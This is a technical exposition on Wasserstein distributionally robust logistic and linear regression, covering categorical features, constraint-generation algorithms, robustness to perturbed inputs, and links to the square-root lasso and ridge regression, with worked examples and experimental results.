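These impossible values affect the fitted model. An adversary restricted to real categories can switch z at a correctly classified point, which changes the margin from β to −β and raises the log loss by β. An adversary who can choose any number can move z further in the same direction, raising the loss by nearly 2β per unit of transport cost. For small ε, the penalty is therefore 2εβ instead of εβ. In 2,000 simulations, the version that allowed any number shrank the coefficient so much that the true value lay outside the middle 70% of its estimates at every sample size. More data did not fix this because ε was proportional to 1/√N, so the bias shrank no faster than the spread of the estimates.

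In this example, halving ε would fix the problem, and cross-validation might well find the smaller value. With several features, changing ε does not generally make the two models agree. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, generated 100 data sets of 20 points and 20 binary features for each of six loss functions, and chose ε by cross-validation. The average loss on new data tended to fall as they treated more features as binary.

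### One constraint for every combination

Write the model's score as β·x + w·z + b, where x contains the numerical features, z the encoded categories and b is an intercept. The transport cost is now the distance between the numerical features, plus the number of categories that change, plus κ if the label flips. (Both papers also allow a root of the number of changed categories, but use the number itself in their experiments.)

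For training point i, let mᵢ(z) = yᵢ(β·xᵢ + w·z + b) be the margin if its categories were z, and let Δᵢ(z) be the number of categories in which z differs from the recorded ones. The numerical features behave as before, so the adversary gains nothing by moving them once λ ≥ ‖β‖∗. But it may now choose any combination of categories. The training problem is

min over β, w, b, λ and s of λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

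subject to, for every i and every possible z,

log(1 + exp(−mᵢ(z))) − λΔᵢ(z) ≤ sᵢ,

log(1 + exp(mᵢ(z))) − λ(Δᵢ(z) + κ) ≤ sᵢ,

and ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ.

This program is convex but very large. With 22 binary features, there are over four million combinations and therefore over eight million constraints per training point. Each additional binary feature doubles both counts.

### Finding the most violated constraint

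A solver doesn't need to list all these constraints if it can quickly find one that a proposed solution violates. Selvi and colleagues find one by sorting. For a fixed model, the log loss depends on z only through the margin, which is a sum of separate contributions from the categories, and the transport cost depends only on how many categories change. So for each possible number of changes, the worst case is to make the changes that lower the margin most.

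Suppose a point has margin 1 and three categorical features with four possible values each. The most damaging change to each feature lowers the margin by 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. Let λ = 0.3.

| Categories changed | Margin | Log loss | Log loss minus transport price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.674 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 1.387 | 0.787 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 1.541 | 0.641 |

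Changing the first two categories is best, so sᵢ must be at least 0.787. Only these four of the 64 combinations can be optimal. The constraints for flipped labels work the same way, except that the adversary looks for changes that raise mᵢ(z). For each training point, the search takes time roughly proportional to the number of coefficients plus the square of the number of categorical features. Better data structures can reduce the square to a near-linear term.

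This search is enough to prove that the whole problem can be solved to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solutions in a region and repeatedly shrinks it using one violated constraint at a time. The number of steps depends on the number of variables, which is small here, and not on the number of constraints. The proof also relies on the structure of the loss. For arbitrary losses, Selvi and colleagues prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard, even with one training point and no numerical features.

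### Adding constraints as needed

The ellipsoid method is too slow in practice, so Selvi and colleagues use a column-and-constraint method. It starts with few constraints or none and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the program with the current constraints. Leaving constraints out can only lower the minimum, so this gives a lower bound on the true optimum.
2. Search every training point for the most violated constraint of each kind, one for kept labels and one for flipped labels.
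3. Raise the values sᵢ enough to satisfy all the missing constraints. This gives a feasible solution and therefore an upper bound.
4. Stop if the bounds agree. Otherwise, add the violated constraints and solve again.

The method must finish because there are finitely many constraints, but it could need exponentially many rounds. The implementation also deletes constraints that have become irrelevant, but it deletes each one at most once so that it cannot cycle forever.

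The "columns" are new variables that come with each constraint. They allow a specialised solver to handle the log loss. The inequality log(1 + eᶜ) ≤ a is equivalent to e⁻ᵃ + eᶜ⁻ᵃ ≤ 1, which we can split into

u + v ≤ 1, e⁻ᵃ ≤ u and eᶜ⁻ᵃ ≤ v.

The last two inequalities each require a triple of numbers to lie in the exponential cone, the closure of the set of triples (r, s, t) with s > 0 and r ≥ s exp(t/s). Interior-point solvers can optimise over this cone in polynomial time. Selvi and colleagues found that their method ran much faster when they used the exponential-cone algorithm in MOSEK, a commercial solver.

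Belbasi and colleagues extend the method to other convex losses with a Lipschitz constant, including several used in regression. Since a regression prediction can be too high or too low, the search has to check changes in both directions. They also add at most one constraint per training point in each round, instead of two in total.

Letting each category vary continuously between its real values, to avoid the exponential number of constraints, does not make the problem easier. Belbasi and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same optimum if the transport cost is chosen suitably, for example so that half a switch has half the transport cost. The loss minus a multiple of the transport cost is then a convex function on a region whose corners are the real categories, so it is highest at a corner. For the log loss, however, they know of no finite convex program for the continuous version.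 Approximating the log loss with five linear pieces gives one, but solving it took a median of 383 seconds with 1,000 points and 30 features, half of them categorical. Their own method took 0.6 seconds without approximating the loss.

### No equivalent penalty

With numerical features only, letting κ grow to infinity turns robust logistic regression into ordinary fitting plus ε‖β‖∗. This equivalence fails once there are categories. Take a single training point with label −1, one numerical feature x and one binary feature z = 0, and let κ = ∞ and ε < 1. Selvi and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is

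log loss + ε · max(|β|, g),

where g is the increase in log loss when z switches from 0 to 1. For β = 1, w = 3 and b = 0, g is about 2.36 if x = 0 but only 0.12 if x = −5. The added term is therefore 2.36ε in the first case and ε in the second, although the coefficients are the same. No function of the coefficients alone can produce both.

The result rules out a penalty that someone could write down before seeing the data, although for a given training set one can still define a penalty as the worst-case loss minus the average loss. Belbasi and colleagues prove a similar result for all the non-constant losses they study, as long as there is at least one feature of each kind and the radius is large enough.

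### Error rates and run times

Selvi and colleagues tested their model on 14 UCI data sets with only categorical features, averaging over 100 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. They chose ε by cross-validation. The table gives error rates in percent for six of the data sets. Both robust models use a label cost equal to the number of categorical features. The lasso column shows logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

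| Data set | Points | Categorical features | Ordinary | Lasso | Robust, categories as numbers | Robust, exact | Seconds for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 277 | 9 | 29.6 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 215 |
| SPECT | 267 | 22 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 39 |
| Lymphography | 148 | 18 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 155 |
| House votes | 435 | 16 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 106 |
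| Splices | 3,189 | 60 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 4,394 |
| Audiology | 226 | 69 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 16 |

Selvi and colleagues emphasise that at least one of their four variants had the lowest error on 12 of the 14 data sets, including ties. This count is generous because they picked the best variant for each data set after seeing the test errors. The single variant in the table still does well, with a lower error than the version with numbers on 12 data sets, usually by less than one percentage point, and a lower error than the lasso on 10.

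On the Audiology data set, the lasso cut the error from 14.2% to 3.1%, while the exact robust model gave no improvement. Adding a lasso penalty to the robust model reduced its error to 3.9%, so a modeller with many coefficients and few data points may want both robustness and the penalty.

The gains require a lot of computing time. Ordinary logistic regression took less than nine seconds on every data set, whereas the exact robust model took up to 73 minutes.

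Belbasi and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight data sets, this time also tuning the label cost. For the log loss, the exact model had a lower error than the model that treats categories as numbers on five data sets, and the two tied on two others. The largest improvement was on Lymphography, where the error fell from 17.4% to 14.7%. On SPECT the exact model was slightly worse, at 18.4% against 17.9%, which reverses the earlier result. Differences of half a point appear to depend on the details of the experiment, but the results overall favour the exact model.

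### Attacks on new data points

The adversary so far has been a device for making the fitted model cautious, but a real attacker may also change the inputs after training. For example, a spammer may edit an email to get past a filter. A common model assumes that the attacker adds a vector v of length at most α to the features of each new point, choosing v to maximise the loss. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on training points attacked in the same way. This is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of order infinity and radius α, with labels fixed.

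Adversarial training does not account for sampling error, and models trained this way often overfit even more than ordinary ones. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) therefore protect against both sampling error and perturbed inputs in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. They allow any distribution in an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the training data, then let an attacker perturb every point drawn from it.

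The attacker raises the log loss most by lowering the margin as far as possible. The largest possible reduction is αD(β), where D(β) is the dual norm of β for whichever norm limits the attack. (This may differ from the norm in the transport cost.) The worst log loss under attack is therefore

log(1 + exp(−y β·x + αD(β))).

As a function of the margin, this is the log loss shifted sideways. It is still convex and its slope is still below 1 in absolute value, so the program from the previous section still applies, with the two constraints for each training point changed to

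log(1 + exp(−mᵢ + αD(β))) ≤ sᵢ and

log(1 + exp(mᵢ + αD(β))) − λκ ≤ sᵢ.

The program remains convex because D(β) is convex and log(1 + eᶜ) increases with c.

Take the three points from the previous section, with β = 1 and margins of 2, 0.5 and −1. An attack of size α = 0.5 lowers the margins to 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which raises the average log loss from 0.638 to 0.865. With ε = 0.1 and κ = ∞, the worst-case loss under attack is 0.965. With κ = 1 it is 1.103, compared with 0.838 without the attack. Flipping the first label now raises that point's loss by 2.38 instead of 2, because the attack lowers the margin whichever label the point has.

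### A second ball around auxiliary data

With few training points, a ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many distributions that are very different from it. The 2024 paper uses a second data set to exclude some of them. This auxiliary data could come from another region, another group of people or a program that generates synthetic records. If the true distribution is within ε of the training data and within ε₂ of the auxiliary data, it lies in both balls, so the adversary only needs to consider their intersection.

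The second radius must cover the sampling error of the auxiliary data plus the distance between the two underlying distributions. That distance is usually unknown, so Selvi and colleagues choose both radii by cross-validation. They discard pairs of radii for which ε + ε₂ is less than the Wasserstein distance between the two data sets, because the two balls then do not overlap.

Two balls mean two transport prices, λ and λ₂. For each training point xᵢ, auxiliary point x̃ⱼ and label y, the adversary looks for the x that maximises

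loss(x, y) − λ‖x − xᵢ‖ − λ₂‖x − x̃ⱼ‖.

With one ball, the best x was either at xᵢ or infinitely far away. Now it may be somewhere other than the two data points, so the simple formula no longer applies.

Selvi and colleagues state that the resulting training problem is NP-hard even with one training point and one auxiliary point. Their proof rewrites it as a two-stage robust problem, a class that is NP-hard in general. This does not show that the training problem itself is NP-hard, because an NP-hard class can contain easy problems. For a fixed model, the search for the worst-case x is still one-dimensional, because a small convex program finds the x with the smallest penalty for each value of β·x. However, the usual method does not give an exact finite convex program for training.

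They solve an approximation instead. For each combination of i, j and y, it splits the vector yβ into two parts, u + v = yβ, with ‖u‖∗ ≤ λ and ‖v‖∗ ≤ λ₂. For any x, the definition of the dual norm gives

y β·x = u·x + v·x ≥ u·xᵢ + v·x̃ⱼ − λ‖x − xᵢ‖ − λ₂‖x − x̃ⱼ‖.

Since the log loss has slope of at most 1, the maximum above is at most

log(1 + exp(−u·xᵢ − v·x̃ⱼ + αD(β))).

Replacing the maximum with this expression gives a convex program in which the solver chooses the splits along with β. An exact program would allow a different split for each slope of the log loss, so using a single split can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it. Setting v = 0 and λ₂ = 0 recovers the program with one ball, so the solver can leave out auxiliary data that do not help.

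The program is large because it needs a split for every combination of training point, auxiliary point and label. With 1,000 training points and 1,000 auxiliary points, that makes two million vectors. Selvi and colleagues suggest adding constraints gradually, as in the method for categorical features, but have not yet done so.

### Results with attacks

The first experiments used ten UCI data sets, with 15% of each for training and 40% for testing. A statistical generator fitted to the remaining 45% produced the auxiliary data. The table gives percentage error rates on five of these data sets under Euclidean attacks of size 0.05, averaged over ten random splits. "Pooled" means adversarial training on a weighted mixture of the training and auxiliary data.

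| Data set | Training points | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, pooled | One ball | Two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECT | 24 | 33.8 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| Audiology | 33 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Ecoli | 50 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Contraceptive | 220 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| Spambase | 690 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Using two balls gave the lowest error on all ten data sets, and using one ball gave the second lowest. Adding the first ball to adversarial training lowered the error by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the second lowered it by another 1.5 points. The second ball helped most on some of the smallest training sets and made almost no difference on Spambase, the largest.

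The auxiliary data were unusually good, because the generator learned from three times as many real records as the training set contained. This setup is realistic if privacy rules prevent the modeller from using those records directly. Otherwise, the modeller could train on the real records, and the experiments did not include this obvious alternative. The experiments also assumed that the modeller knows the size and norm of the attack.

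In a second experiment, the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s using 1,000 MNIST images for training and 1,000 auxiliary images from EMNIST, a larger collection that includes digits written by other people. Under a Euclidean attack of size 128/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, ordinary logistic regression misclassified 99.9% of the test images. The error was 3.4% with adversarial training, 2.4% with one ball and 2.1% with two. Without an attack, the error was 1.55% for ordinary logistic regression, 0.64% with one ball and 0.53% with two.

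## Linear regression with absolute and squared loss

In linear regression, the label y is usually called the response, and the loss depends on the residual r = y − β·x. For both the absolute loss |r| and the squared loss r², the worst case has a short formula if data points can move anywhere and the order p suits the loss. This formula replaces the adversary in the training problem with a penalty on the coefficients.

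### Absolute loss

Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the absolute loss with an order-1 ball, and let the adversary move the response as well as the features. Stack the two into one vector z = (x, y). The residual is then the weighted sum (−β, 1)·z. The absolute loss is therefore a convex function of z with Lipschitz constant ‖(−β, 1)‖∗, and the earlier formula for such losses with p = 1 gives

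worst-case loss = (1/N) Σᵢ |yᵢ − β·xᵢ| + ε‖(−β, 1)‖∗.

In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues derive this kind of bound from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, without using the dual. By this theorem, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the most that the expected value of a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can differ between them. The mean absolute residual under any distribution in the ball is therefore at most ε‖(−β, 1)‖∗ above or below its training value.

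With the absolute loss, the adversary can attain the worst case by moving every point a distance ε in the direction that pushes its residual further from zero, whereas with the log loss it could only approach the worst case. Since no point moves further than ε, the resulting distribution lies in the ball of radius ε for every order p. The Lipschitz upper bound also holds for every p, so the worst-case expected absolute loss does not depend on p.

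### Why the extra 1 appears

The 1 in (−β, 1) is the coefficient of the response y in the residual, so raising y by 1 raises the residual by 1, whatever β is.

Suppose three training points have residuals 1, −2 and 2, with one feature, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. The average absolute residual is about 1.667. If the response cannot move, the adversary shifts each feature by 0.2 and adds 0.1, for a worst case of 1.767. If the response can move too, the result depends on how we measure the distance between two points (x, y):

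- With the ℓ∞ norm, the feature and the response can both shift by 0.2. This adds 0.1 + 0.2 and gives 1.967.
- With the ℓ2 norm, the best diagonal move adds 0.2 × √1.25, which gives 1.890.
- With the ℓ1 norm, the two shifts share a total of 0.2. The adversary moves only the response, because that changes the residual twice as fast, and the worst case is 1.867.

The three norms also affect the fitted model differently. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty is ε(‖β‖₁ + 1), and the extra 1 doesn't change the fit because it only adds a constant. Under the ℓ1 norm, the penalty is ε times the larger of 1 and the largest absolute coefficient, so it doesn't affect β until some coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value. Under the ℓ2 norm, the penalty is ε√(‖β‖₂² + 1), which behaves like a squared penalty near β = 0 and grows like ε‖β‖₂ for large coefficients.

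A joint norm gives a one-unit change in the response the same weight as a one-unit change in each feature, which is arbitrary if one is in dollars and the other in years. The modeller can adjust the relative weight by using the norm of (x, cy) instead of (x, y). The 1 in the penalty then becomes 1/c, and as c grows, the penalty approaches ε‖β‖∗. The constant c has the same role as the label cost κ in logistic regression. Setting c = ∞ has the same drawback as setting κ = ∞, because every distribution in the ball then has the same responses as the data.

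### Simulations with outliers

Chen and Paschalidis propose their model for data with outliers, arguing that the ball contains some distributions that give the outliers very little probability. It does, but the adversary picks the distribution with the highest loss, which is unlikely to be one of these. The formula above gives every training point the same weight, 1/N, so any resistance to outliers must come from the penalty and from the absolute loss, which grows more slowly than the squared loss.

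Their simulations used training sets of 100 points with 20 features, and each point had a 30% chance of being an outlier. The test sets had 60 points and no outliers. The results are averages over 10 data sets. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance ranged from 0.05 to 2, and the correlation between features ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. In the main experiment, every true coefficient was 0.5. The outliers had about 5 added to each feature, and their responses were five noise standard deviations too high.

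The comparison included the robust model with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It also included the absolute loss with a plain ℓ2 or ℓ1 penalty on β, which corresponds to a robust model in which the response cannot be moved. The other methods were ridge regression (squared loss plus a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients), the lasso (squared loss plus a multiple of the sum of absolute coefficients), the elastic net (squared loss plus both penalties) and M-estimation (which gives large residuals less weight).

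| True coefficients | Outliers in | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | Features and response | Robust model with ℓ2 norm, on all four accuracy measures |
| All 0.5 | Features only | Elastic net and ridge, with the ℓ2 robust model about equal |
| Mostly zero, largest 0.05 | Features and response | Robust model with ℓ∞ norm and the absolute loss with an ℓ1 penalty |
| Mostly zero, largest 0.05 | Features only | The same two, with the elastic net and lasso comparable when the signal was strong enough |

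The "features only" rows are a mild test because those outliers have unusual features but their responses still follow the true linear relationship. This makes them informative points, and the squared loss unsurprisingly performed well with them.

The ℓ2 robust model clearly beat the absolute loss with a plain ℓ2 penalty, although the two differ only in the extra 1. Chen and Paschalidis conclude that it is unreasonable to forbid changes in the response, because this treats any two points with different responses as infinitely far apart. But there may be a simpler reason. They report that, when all true coefficients were 0.5, most of the other methods based on the absolute loss set every coefficient to zero, because the penalty dominated the loss.

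This probably has to do with the values of ε they tried. Their search started at the square root of 0.5% of the largest entry of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is roughly 5 or more in the main experiment. But an ℓ1 penalty sets all the coefficients to zero at about ε = 2, and a plain ℓ2 penalty does so at about ε = 8, so these penalties give all-zero fits over most of the search range. The penalty √(‖β‖₂² + 1) is flat at zero, so it almost never sets all the coefficients exactly to zero, however large ε is. Including smaller values in the search might have removed much of the difference.

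### Squared loss

For the squared loss, the order-1 worst case is infinite, because the loss grows faster than the transport cost. Blanchet and colleagues therefore use order 2. Suppose first that the response cannot move. Shifting the features of a point by a distance t can raise the size of its residual from |r| to |r| + t‖β‖∗, so the inner maximisation is

sup over t ≥ 0 of [ (|r| + t‖β‖∗)² − λt² ].

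Expanding the square gives

r² + 2|r|‖β‖∗t − (λ − ‖β‖∗²)t².

If λ < ‖β‖∗², this grows without limit as t increases. If λ > ‖β‖∗², it is a downward parabola in t with its peak at t = |r|‖β‖∗/(λ − ‖β‖∗²), where its value is

r² λ/(λ − ‖β‖∗²).

Every training point's squared residual is multiplied by the same factor, so averaging over the data is easy. Write M for the mean squared error on the training set, (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ². The dual is

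min over λ > ‖β‖∗² of [ λε² + Mλ/(λ − ‖β‖∗²) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives ε² = M‖β‖∗²/(λ − ‖β‖∗²)², and therefore

λ = ‖β‖∗² + ‖β‖∗√M/ε.

With this λ, the first term of the dual equals ε²‖β‖∗² + ε‖β‖∗√M, and the second equals M + ε‖β‖∗√M. Their sum is a perfect square:

worst-case loss = (√M + ε‖β‖∗)².

(If every residual is zero, the dual approaches ε²‖β‖∗² as λ falls towards ‖β‖∗², so the formula still holds.)

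Take the residuals 1, −2 and 2 again, with ‖β‖∗ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. The mean squared error is 3 and the worst-case loss is (√3 + 0.1)² ≈ 3.356. The best λ is about 4.58, and the adversary makes these moves:

| Training residual | Distance moved | New residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 1.058 |
| −2 | 0.231 | −2.115 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 2.115 |

The mean squared distance is 0.04, exactly ε². Each point moves in proportion to its residual, so every residual grows by 5.8%. Other ways of using the budget increase the mean squared error less. It reaches 3.343 if every point moves by 0.2, and 3.241 if the whole budget is used to move a single point with one of the larger residuals.

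The triangle inequality explains why the square root appears. The root mean squared error is a Euclidean length, up to a constant factor. Changing the residuals can increase this length by at most the length of the changes, which is at most ε‖β‖∗. The increase is largest when the changes are a positive multiple of the residuals.

The same argument works for any power of the absolute residual if the order of the Wasserstein distance matches the power. It also works for the squared hinge loss in classification, with a distance of order 2. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) identifies the losses for which the worst case turns exactly into a norm penalty of this kind, and proves that there are no others. This makes several problems tractable even though their losses have no Lipschitz constant.

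### How the transport cost picks the penalty

Minimising (√M + ε‖β‖∗)² over β gives the same coefficients as minimising √M + ε‖β‖∗, because √M + ε‖β‖∗ is never negative. If the response can also move, and the transport distance counts its changes the same as changes in a feature, the derivation is identical with (−β, 1) in place of β.

A data set with two training points shows how much the choice of cost matters. Both points have x = 1, and their responses are 0 and 2. For a model without an intercept, M = (β − 1)² + 1, so ordinary least squares gives β = 1. The table shows the penalties and the fitted β at ε = 0.2.

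| Norm for distance | Penalty if the response is fixed | Fitted β | Penalty if the response can move | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute coefficients | 0.80 | The same sum plus 1 | 0.80 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of β | 0.80 | √(‖β‖₂² + 1) | 0.87 |
| ℓ1 | Largest absolute coefficient | 0.80 | Larger of 1 and that coefficient | 1.00 |

With a single feature, the three norms agree when the response is fixed. Letting the response move raises the worst-case loss in every row but never shrinks the coefficient further. In the last two rows, the coefficient shrinks less because the adversary uses some or all of its budget to move the response, and no choice of β can reduce the effect of that movement.

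The modeller can also set a different transport cost for each feature. Doubling the cost per unit of moving a feature halves the weight of its coefficient in the penalty. If a feature cannot move at all, its coefficient is not penalised. This is the case for the intercept, which is the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1.

### The square-root lasso

With the ℓ∞ norm on the features and a fixed response, the robust problem is

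min over β of [ √M + ε‖β‖₁ ].

This is the square-root lasso, which statisticians introduced in 2011 for other reasons. Blanchet and colleagues proved that it is a Wasserstein DRO problem and that its penalty coefficient is the radius of the ball. Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor had derived the square-root lasso in 2008 from a robust problem that perturbs the training features directly, without a set of distributions. In the newer version, the radius has a statistical meaning, which helps with choosing ε from data.

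The ordinary lasso minimises M plus a multiple of ‖β‖₁, and the right penalty coefficient depends on the scale of the response. Converting the response from dollars to cents, for example, makes all residuals and coefficients 100 times larger. In the square-root lasso, both terms grow by a factor of 100, so the same ε gives the same model. In the lasso, M grows by a factor of 10,000 but ‖β‖₁ grows by a factor of only 100, so the penalty coefficient must be 100 times larger to give the same model. A good penalty coefficient for the lasso also depends on the standard deviation of the noise, which the modeller rarely knows. Stefansson and colleagues call the square-root lasso pivotal because a good coefficient for it does not depend on this standard deviation.

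The two methods still produce the same models as their penalty coefficients vary. If M is the training error, the gradient of √M is the gradient of M divided by 2√M. So a square-root lasso fit with radius ε and nonzero training error is also a lasso fit with penalty coefficient 2ε√M, where M is evaluated at that fit.

In simulations by Blanchet and colleagues, the penalty greatly reduced test error when training data were scarce. The simulations used 300 features, of which only three affected the response, and noise with a variance of 100, so even the true model would have a test error of about 100. With 350 training points, ordinary least squares had a mean squared test error of 703, against 117 for the square-root lasso with ε chosen by cross-validation. With 10,000 training points, ordinary least squares did slightly better, at 108 against 113. On a real diabetes data set with 64 predictors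 and 142 training points, the test error was 1.38 for ordinary least squares and 0.57 for the square-root lasso. These large gains are from regularisation in general, and the experiments did not compare the square-root lasso with the lasso or ridge regression.

### Why ridge regression needs a weaker adversary

Ridge regression minimises M + α‖β‖₂² for some constant α. With the ℓ2 norm and a fixed response, the robust objective is

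(√M + ε‖β‖₂)² = M + 2ε‖β‖₂√M + ε²‖β‖₂².

The last term is a ridge penalty with α = ε², but the middle term keeps the objective from being equivalent to ridge regression. It arises because the adversary can push each residual away from zero.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, remove this term by restricting the adversary. (Tikhonov regularisation is another name for the ridge penalty.) Their martingale constraint lets the adversary spread the probability at each training point over other locations, as long as its mean stays at that point.

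To see the effect, let v be the random displacement of the features of a training point with residual r. The expected loss after the move is

E(r − β·v)² = r² − 2r β·E[v] + E(β·v)².

The constraint makes E[v] = 0, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is at most ‖β‖∗²E‖v‖², and the budget limits the average of E‖v‖² over the training points to ε². The worst-case loss is therefore

M + ε²‖β‖∗².

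The adversary attains the worst-case loss by splitting the probability at each point in half and moving the halves a distance ε in opposite directions, chosen to change β·x as much as possible. With the ℓ2 norm, minimising this worst-case loss is exactly ridge regression.

In the three-residual example, the worst-case loss falls from 3.356 to 3 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 3.01. When ε is small, the constraint removes almost all of the increase in loss that the adversary can cause, because that increase is now of order ε² instead of ε. To raise the loss to 3.356, the constrained adversary would need a radius of about 1.19, roughly six times the original. In the two-point example, ridge regression with α = 0.04 gives β ≈ 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the unconstrained robust fit.

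The constraint is reasonable if the features contain measurement errors that average to zero, but it poorly describes systematic changes, such as those caused by recalibrating a sensor.

As with the lasso, taking the square root does not change which nonzero models are available. A nonzero fit with the penalty ε‖β‖₂ and positive training error is also a ridge fit with α = ε√M/‖β‖₂. In the two-point example, ridge regression with α ≈ 0.26 reproduces β ≈ 0.80. The unsquared penalty gives β = 0 at any ε above about 0.71 in this example, but ridge regression only approaches β = 0 as α grows.

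The martingale constraint also helps explain the squared penalty in logistic regression. The second derivative of the log loss is at most 1/4, and Li and colleagues use this to show that the worst case over the smaller, constrained set of distributions is at most the average log loss plus the usual squared penalty, with the penalty term equal to ε²‖β‖₂²/8.

### Between ridge regression and the full worst case

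Li and colleagues also relax the constraint by letting the average destination of each point lie up to a distance τ from the point. Setting τ = 0 gives ridge regression and a large enough τ gives the full order-2 worst case. If τ ≤ ε, the worst-case loss for the squared loss is

M + ε²‖β‖∗² + 2τ‖β‖∗ · (average absolute residual).

For the three residuals with ε = 0.2, the worst-case losses are:

| Allowed average shift τ | Worst-case loss |
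|---|---|
| 0 | 3.010 |
| 0.1 | 3.177 |
| 0.2 | 3.343 |
| 0.231 or more | 3.356 |

Beyond 0.231 the constraint has no effect, because the unconstrained adversary does not move any point further than that.

Li and colleagues ran experiments on three real data sets: house prices, cars' fuel consumption and a regression task known as Mg. They trained on 60% of the points and attacked the features of the rest. Under strong attacks, the relaxed model predicted better than both ridge regression and ordinary least squares. But the relaxed model and ridge regression had the same radius (ε² = 0.08). The relaxed model then has the ridge penalty plus another, so it is more heavily regularised. Ridge regression with a larger α might have done as well, but the experiments did not test this.

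### What it costs to solve

Robust linear regression costs about as much as the regularised regressions it resembles. For the absolute loss with the ℓ∞ norm, the training problem is the linear program

min over β, s and u of (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ + ε Σⱼ uⱼ

subject to −sᵢ ≤ yᵢ − β·xᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every training point and −uⱼ ≤ βⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature.

The linear program has N + 2d variables and 2N + 2d constraints, with no variables for λ or the adversary's distribution. With the ℓ2 norm, a constraint on the Euclidean length of β replaces the constraints on the uⱼ. If the adversary can also move the response, the constraint is on the length of (−β, 1) instead. Either way, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which is a linear program with added constraints on Euclidean lengths.

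The squared loss also leads to a second-order cone program:

min over β, a and b of a + εb subject to √(Σᵢ rᵢ²) ≤ a√N and ‖β‖∗ ≤ b.

General-purpose solvers handle both types of program in polynomial time, and there is specialised software for the square-root lasso, such as the R package flare, which Blanchet and colleagues used. Ridge regression takes even less computation, because its solution comes from a single system of d linear equations. The relaxed martingale problem is the least convenient to solve. Its worst-case loss is convex in β, but the program that Li and colleagues derive has extra variables and need not be jointly convex in all its variables. They therefore minimise over β alone with a subgradient method, a variant of gradient descent that works even where the objective has kinks.

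If the features are restricted, for example to positive values, the formulas for the absolute and squared losses are only upper bounds. The concave-pieces method is still exact for the absolute loss on any convex support, but it does not apply to the squared loss, which is not a maximum of finitely many concave functions.

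## Linear regression between the square-root lasso and adversarial training

The squared loss has a finite worst case for every order p from 2 to ∞. At p = 2, the robust problem is the square-root lasso if the ℓ∞ norm measures feature distance. At p = ∞, it is adversarial training, in which every training point can move by up to ε. Stefansson and colleagues study the whole range, assuming the adversary can move features but not responses, and find that most properties of the two endpoints also hold in between.

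### A budget for each data point

If the adversary moves the features of point i by a distance tᵢ, the size of its residual can grow from |rᵢ| to |rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖∗. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is

max over t₁, …, t_N ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖∗)² subject to (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

Each training point has its own perturbation budget tᵢ, and ε and p limit the total.

This is simpler than the original problem, in which the adversary can also split the probability at one point among several destinations. To see why splitting doesn't help, let ν = tᵖ be the transport cost of moving a point. The loss at that point is then

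r² + 2|r|‖β‖∗ν^(1/p) + ‖β‖∗²ν^(2/p),

which is concave in ν when p ≥ 2. Moving all the probability at the average cost is therefore at least as damaging as sending parts of it to destinations with different costs. When p < 2, the last term is convex, splitting pays without limit, and the worst case is infinite.

For p = 2, as in the previous section, the best budgets are proportional to the residuals, and the worst-case loss is (√M + ε‖β‖∗)², where M is the mean squared error on the training set. For p = ∞, the constraint says only that no tᵢ can exceed ε, so the adversary sets them all equal to ε. The worst-case loss is then

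(1/N) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖β‖∗)².

For the residuals 1, −2 and 2 from the previous section, with ‖β‖∗ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and p = ∞, the worst case moves each residual 0.1 further from zero, to 1.1, −2.1 and 2.1. The worst-case loss is therefore (1.21 + 4.41 + 4.41)/3 ≈ 3.343.

| Order p | Budget for the residual 1 | Budget for each residual of size 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 3.356 |
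| 3 | 0.155 | 0.216 | 3.350 |
| 6 | 0.181 | 0.207 | 3.346 |
| ∞ | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3.343 |

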